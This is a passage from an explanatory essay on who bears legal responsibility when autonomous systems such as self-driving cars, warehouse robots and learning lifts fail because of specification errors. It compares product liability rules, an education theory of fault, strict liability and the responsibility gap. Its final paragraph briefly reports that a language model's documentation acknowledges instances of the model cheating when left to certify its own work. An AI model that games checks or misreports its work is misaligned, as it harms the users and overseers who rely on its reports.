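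This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, but it is still difficult to turn into a specification. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter in a book on robots and criminal law, contrasts precise traffic rules such as speed limits with open-textured ones such as the duty to drive carefully, which depend on context. A programmer can write down a speed limit, but she needs as much judgement to interpret "careful and competent" as to interpret California's rule on slowing down for pedestrians.

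The Act applies the standard to a level of safety, which regulators could measure over millions of miles. A fleet could meet it and still make mistakes no careful driver would. Driving on after hitting someone, as Cruise's taxi did, is careless however many uneventful trips the fleet has made. The fleet's record is the better basis for deciding whether to allow such cars, but it is a poor basis for judging a single crash. A separate British statute of 2018 requires the insurer of a self-driving vehicle to compensate the victim first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible.

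The British Act also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way an authorised vehicle drives itself. In Arizona, by contrast, criminal investigations of Uber over the death in Tempe ended in March 2019, and prosecutors later charged the car's test operator. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* describes this as typical of a tendency to look for responsibility among users instead of programmers.

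The chapter argues that a programmer's criminal responsibility should depend on whether she could foresee and control the risk. It would be easier to hold her responsible for a badly designed algorithm than for pictures that someone else labelled wrongly. That distinction would be hard to apply to a detector that ignores construction workers, because the mistake may lie in labelling rules that several people handled. The chapter notes that "programmer" is a simplification for a long list of people.

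### Conformity, expectations and disclosure

These rules ask about different things, and some ask about more than one.

| Rule | Conformity | Expectations | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | Did the product match its intended design? | | |
| Design defect | | In some states, was it as safe as users expect? | |
| Warning defect | | | Did users get reasonable warnings? |
| *Spearin* | Did the builder follow the owner's plans? | | |
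| *Boyle* | Did the equipment match approved specifications? | | Did the contractor reveal the dangers it knew? |
| *Højgaard* | Did the work meet the promised result? | | |
| EU directive | Did it meet mandatory safety rules? | Was it as safe as people are entitled to expect? | Did the company hand over its evidence? |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Can the vehicle travel legally? | Is it as safe as a careful and competent driver? | |

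Risk-utility, the design test that many states prefer, fits none of the columns because it compares the product with an alternative the company could have built. *Højgaard* belongs under conformity only because the twenty-year lifetime was written into the contract. If E.ON had merely expected the foundations to last, its case would have been much weaker.

Conformity rules work best between parties who negotiated the specification. Spearin and the Navy could each read the plans and decide what to promise, but Boyle and the woman in Tempe could not. If liability to them depended only on whether the machine met its specification, the company and its customer could decide between themselves how much danger a stranger must accept. Under the consumer-expectations and risk-utility tests, courts apply a standard that the contracting parties did not set, but designers are less certain in advance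 what will satisfy a court.

A warning to a buyer or user can prevent an accident, but only if somebody knows about the danger. The engineers of Mars Polar Lander could have warned the programmers, because they had measured the false signals from its legs, but nobody at the Brooklyn Navy Yard could have warned Spearin about a dam they had never heard of. The European duty to hand over evidence comes too late to prevent the accident, but it doesn't depend on what the company knew beforehand, so it can uncover a specification error that the company missed.

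## Proposals for who should answer for a specification error

Negligence law makes careless people pay for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, so it is hard to apply when a robot's behavior surprises everyone who built it. Smart and colleagues compare developing a robot to coaching, because developers can't fully control what it will do in a new situation. But developers, and the procurers who turn their parts into a product, do control how much they test the robot and what they tell each other about it. Smart and colleagues therefore propose looking for fault in this testing and communication, an approach they call an education theory of fault.

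### Four failures and four duties

The theory adds two kinds of failure to syntactic and semantic failure. A *testing failure* occurs when engineers omit a test the system needed or carry it out badly. A *warning failure* occurs when nobody tells users about a problem they could have avoided.

One accident can involve all four kinds of failure. Smart and colleagues give the example of the crash that killed Joshua Brown in his Tesla on 7 May 2016, when, as they describe it, the sensor system misidentified a truck as a cloud. That mistake was syntactic. Failing to translate "detect everything you might run into" into a correct algorithm would be a semantic failure. Never testing the system on white objects lit from behind would be a testing failure, and not telling drivers that it was unreliable with the sun in certain positions would be a warning failure.

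To prevent such failures, Smart and colleagues set out four duties:

1. Developers tell procurers how detection can fail.
2. Procurers tell developers clearly what they want.
3. Developers tell procurers how they turned those wishes into algorithms and sensor thresholds.
4. Procurers tell end-users where the system is safe to use and which dangers they can reasonably avoid.

Under the first duty, a developer might explain that its detector for "a person in a red shirt" only finds red, person-shaped blobs and fails under a blue light. Under the second, a procurer describes scenarios in terms that suit the sensors, such as whether the robot will work by moonlight or among crowds. The third gives the procurer a chance to notice that the developer has misunderstood something.

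The fourth duty requires specific warnings. A notice that a robot may behave unpredictably leaves users with the risk and no way to avoid it. Even a specific warning isn't enough if people can't reasonably follow it. The procurer must then make the product safe without the warning or not sell it. Some cars, for example, drive themselves but need the driver to take over in an emergency. Smart and colleagues cite a report that Ford's engineers dozed off so often while monitoring such cars that the company decided to skip that level of automation.

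Who is responsible depends on the type of failure, and more than one party may share responsibility. Developers are responsible for failing to disclose how detection can go wrong, since they know the sensors best. A semantic failure can begin with a procurer who expressed a requirement badly, but Smart and colleagues place most of the responsibility on whoever translated the requirement, because they should have explained the translation. Testing failures are largely the developer's fault, unless the procurer did not mention an intended use. Responsibility for a warning failure depends on where the warning stopped being passed on.

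### Tests as evidence of good faith

A court would struggle to judge whether an engineer took enough care over the millions of numbers inside a detector, but it can examine a list of tests. Smart and colleagues argue that such a list shows which environments the developer considered and is concrete evidence of diligence. If a user is clearly warned and still takes the robot outside those environments, the fault shifts towards the user.

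One proposal for testing a patrol robot is to have it follow a human guard for a few nights. The guard presses a button on seeing someone suspicious, and the engineers later check whether the software would have approached the same people. Developers wouldn't have to test every situation, and could omit even a relevant test if they showed that the likely harm was too small to justify the cost.

This kind of evidence has weaknesses. The guard's decisions become the standard of correct behaviour, so if he never challenges anyone in a suit, a robot that ignores intruders in suits will pass. Developers also choose most of the tests. The experts who reviewed Mars Polar Lander before its loss found the description of its software testing reassuring.

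### A dispute over a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries crates around a warehouse. One company developed the robot's person detector, another built the robot, and a third runs the warehouse. A visiting delivery driver kneels to pick up a form, and the robot runs into him and breaks his leg. Who is at fault depends on what each company knew and told the others.

| What happened beforehand | At fault under the education theory |
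|---|---|
| The developer's tests showed that the detector often missed kneeling people, but it told nobody | Developer (duty 1) |
| The procurer knew that people would kneel near the robot but didn't mention it, and the developer tested only standing people | Procurer (duty 2) |
| The procurer asked for a detector that finds "anyone on the floor". The developer took this to mean anyone standing on the warehouse floor, and didn't say so | Mostly the developer (duty 3) |
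| The developer disclosed the weakness, but the procurer left it out of the manual | Procurer (duty 4) |
| The manual said to keep the robot out of the loading bay during deliveries, but a manager sent it in | Warehouse company |
| The detector had passed tests with kneeling people, but the fabric of the driver's jacket hid him from the sensor, and nobody knew that any fabric could | Nobody |

Some of these answers are debatable. In the second case, a developer that sells detectors for warehouses could have guessed that people there sometimes kneel. In the third, the procurer's phrase was ambiguous, so the procurer arguably breached its own duty to be clear. Smart and colleagues suggest that their theory could help juries that divide fault by percentage, but they give no method for setting the percentages.

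Fault in the fifth case depends on whether the warehouse could follow the warning. If deliveries arrive all day, the robot might be useless if kept out of the loading bay. The procurer would then be at fault for relying on a warning that nobody could be expected to obey.

### Where telling people is not enough

The delivery driver isn't a developer, a procurer or an end-user, so nobody owed him an explanation under the four duties, and he had no chance to refuse the risk. He could still sue if one company's silence led to his injury. But if all three had spoken openly and decided that occasionally missing a person was acceptable, he would have trouble showing that anyone was at fault. The rule in *Boyle* had a similar result, because a contractor could protect itself from an injured person's claim by disclosing dangers to the government.

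He would also have to work out which row of the table describes his case, and the evidence is in messages between companies he has never dealt with.

Another problem is that a developer may find it cheaper to disclose a weakness than to repair it. Smart and colleagues partly answer this. They expect a company that knows of a danger to respond with more testing, a safeguard or an adequate warning, and they want designers to allow for known malfunctions, just as carmakers must design cars to protect people in a crash, whatever its cause. But the theory alone doesn't require a repair where users can follow a warning. It therefore protects people better as an addition to design defect law than as a replacement.

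Developers can't disclose dangers they don't know about. Smart and colleagues distinguish "known unknowns", such as a kind of lighting that a developer knows it hasn't tested, from "unknown unknowns", which they consider the only truly unforeseeable ones. It can be hard to tell the two apart. In February 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. Smart and colleagues think the designers may never have considered this, because sleeping on floor mats is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. But a manufacturer that sells vacuum cleaners in South Korea could have learned about the practice by asking a few customers. The theory needs a rule about what companies ought to find out, or it will favour those that don't ask. The idea of a testing failure provides part of that rule, because it covers missing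 tests as well as known dangers, but people can still disagree about which tests a careful company would have run.

Smart and colleagues offer the theory as a "provocation" that needs much more work. They don't yet know which tests matter most or what would count as a failure to educate. They also ask how developers can be sure that recorded sensor data or a simulator resembles the place where a robot will work. Without good answers, they write, "we are really just kicking the can down the road". They find the arguments for making manufacturers pay regardless of fault compelling in some contexts, but offer a fault-based theory partly because courts, lawmakers and industry might find it more attractive.

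### Payment without fault

Under *strict liability*, a company must pay for harm however careful it was. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, gives four reasons for applying it to some accidents with driverless cars:

- People injured through no fault of their own deserve compensation.
- The companies that create the car can absorb the cost or spread it among buyers through the price.
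- Nobody has to pay lawyers and experts to search for a fault that may be impossible to establish.
- A predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an uncertain one.

Vladeck limits the proposal to accidents that nobody can reasonably attribute to a car's design or manufacture. In his example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car whose designers programmed it to avoid hitting people above all else. It could swerve into a wall, probably without hurting its passengers, or brake hard and risk a collision with the car behind. Instead it brakes gently and hits her. She would struggle to prove a defect, because no part has broken and a jury might think the car's response was sensible.

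He concedes that such cases may never arise, since courts can infer a defect from a pattern of failures even if engineers can't find the cause. Toyota, for example, received about 60,000 complaints of cars accelerating suddenly. When he wrote his essay, engineers had not identified a specific defect, but Toyota had agreed to a $1.3 billion settlement with owners over their economic losses.

Most specification errors fall outside the proposal, because someone wrote the faulty rule or left something out of it. If the developer misread "on the floor", Vladeck would leave the delivery driver to prove a design defect in the ordinary way. Yet at least three of the four reasons apply just as well to the driver: he is blameless, the companies can spread the cost, and the search for fault is expensive. Vladeck explains that a claimant may need an engineer to show that a safer design was feasible and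 an economist to show that it was worth the money. His reasons therefore support a broader rule than the one he proposes. The main objection is that careful companies would sometimes pay for errors they could not have prevented.

### Whether anyone can be blamed

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some actions of learning machines. An operating manual normally tells the operator what a machine will do, and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But no manual can describe the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning after its sale. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of its actions, and that society must either give up such machines, which he considers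 unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the movements of people in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings.

However, somebody chose what the lift should learn. Matthias's lift tries to minimise overall waiting time, which can be low even if one passenger waits a very long time. If the designers wanted no passenger to wait half an hour but set no limit, the failure was semantic. They could have foreseen that the lift might keep one passenger waiting to shorten the wait for others, even if they couldn't predict which passenger. Matthias's argument is stronger for errors that come from the learning itself, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Even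 then, he accepts in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without properly advertising its dangers, which Smart and colleagues would call a warning failure.

Burton and colleagues analyse the responsibility gap using two conditions for blame. A person must have had enough control for the action to reflect her intentions, and must have understood the action and its likely consequences, unless her ignorance was due to negligence. Designers of self-driving cars may fail the first condition because they can't write down everything they intend, and the second because they can't foresee how the car will behave on every street.

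Burton and colleagues recommend that, before a system goes into use, designers discuss difficult cases with people who understand the technology and have nothing to gain from the result. The group might consider whether a car should cross a solid line to get around an obstacle. It would compare its answer with its general principles and revise either until the two are consistent, a method the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. This could make a specification more complete. It would also make the designers easier to hold responsible, since they could no longer say they hadn't thought of the case. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't settle responsibility for what happens to a system after it is designed.

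Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that Matthias described only one of several gaps:

- In a *culpability gap*, people cause harm but have a legitimate excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented it.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their actions to each other, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI.
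- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation for an official decision.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who design or use a system aren't aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Learning machines are only one cause of culpability gaps. Large organisations created such gaps long before AI, because so many people contributed to each decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against treating a remedy for one gap as a remedy for all. Software that explains its output may help a doctor, but it won't motivate a careless engineer. A new liability law may compensate a victim without making engineers and managers any better able to explain what they did. They call excessive faith in such laws "legal solutionism". They propose, only in outline, designing machines and the organisations around them together, so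 that the whole system responds to relevant human reasons and abilities.

One moral accountability gap they describe is that engineers and others developing a technology find it hard to discuss systematically what it is for, which is close to the subject of the education theory. The second and third duties would make procurers and developers have that discussion, so fulfilling them could be worthwhile even if courts never used them to assign fault.

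### The missing employee

Burton and colleagues also describe a *liability gap*, which concerns compensation rather than blame. In English law, if a warehouse employee carelessly drives a forklift into a visitor, the employer must normally compensate the visitor, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well. This *vicarious liability* depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, which a robot can't do because it isn't a legal person. If a robot replaces the driver and hits a visitor in the same way, the visitor has to show that the company itself was careless, for instance in choosing or maintaining the robot.

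Claims against manufacturers only partly close the liability gap. Under the British consumer protection law that Burton and colleagues examine, a manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect arose after the sale, which is a serious obstacle when a machine's behaviour changes through learning. A negligence claim requires proof of fault.

Burton and colleagues object that employers can reduce their liability by replacing people with machines, even if the machines are more dangerous. They want the law to be "tech neutral", encouraging or discouraging a technology only according to its risks. They propose that the law treat an autonomous system as if it were a person only to make its user liable for the harm it causes. The system would not gain rights or own property.

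This would help the delivery driver more than the education theory does. A human who drove into a kneeling man in plain view would almost certainly have been careless, so the warehouse company would have to compensate him in every row of the table, including the one where nobody was at fault. The comparison is harder to apply where no human does the same job. For example, it is unclear what a careful person would do with only the data that AI Clinician uses.

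### Foresight, compensation and prevention

The disagreement about foresight is partly about how precisely someone must foresee an error. Matthias emphasises that nobody could have predicted the particular action. Smart and colleagues consider it enough that a developer could have found and disclosed the limits within which a system is predictable. Burton and colleagues state the English rule for a company's own negligence in terms of the type of harm, which is closer to Smart and colleagues' view. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* identifies foreseeability as the part of tort law that machines with emergent abilities disrupt. For specification errors, the type of harm seems the better test, because someone who leaves a maximum waiting time out of a lift's objective can foresee long waits without knowing who will be late for what.

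The proposals also differ on whether the same inquiry should determine blame and compensation. Under the education theory, one inquiry determines both, so an injured person may get nothing if everyone behaved well. Vladeck separates them for unexplained accidents. Burton and colleagues would separate them more widely, by making the user pay even if the user was not careless.

These approaches can be combined. The warehouse company could compensate the driver first and then try to recover the money from the procurer or the developer, using the four duties to decide how much each should pay. The duties suit that second dispute well because these companies dealt with each other, directly or through the procurer, and have records of what they said. Britain's 2018 law on self-driving vehicles similarly has the insurer pay first. But if the contract prevents the warehouse company from recovering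 its money, or the developer has gone out of business, the company that pays may be unable to correct the error.

Each proposal is also meant to influence a different decision. The education theory is meant to affect what developers and procurers test and disclose. Strict liability affects the price of a car and how much its makers spend on safety, while vicarious liability affects whether an employer uses a person or a machine. The procurer is often best placed to act on a specification error, because it knows both the job and the technology. But if a detector goes into hundreds of products, its developer can correct a mistake for all of them at once.

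Identifying who should answer for a failure gets harder as more companies contribute to a product. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car whose maker buys digital systems from another company, and those systems may include machine learning from a third company and data from many other drivers. Vladeck would make all the companies jointly liable for unexplained failures in such a car, so that nobody has to trace the cause to one of them. The European directive also spares the victim that task, by allowing a claim against the manufacturer of the whole product.

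The four duties are even harder to apply to general-purpose language models. A developer may sell the same model to thousands of procurers without discussing a warehouse or a hospital with any of them, so the second and third duties have little to apply to. The developer then discloses problems through published documents, such as OpenAI's 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which acknowledges instances of cheating. A procurer who read that and still let the model certify its own work unchecked would have a weak defence under the education theory. The developer's responsibility is less clear, because it gave the warning but was also the only company that could retrain the model.
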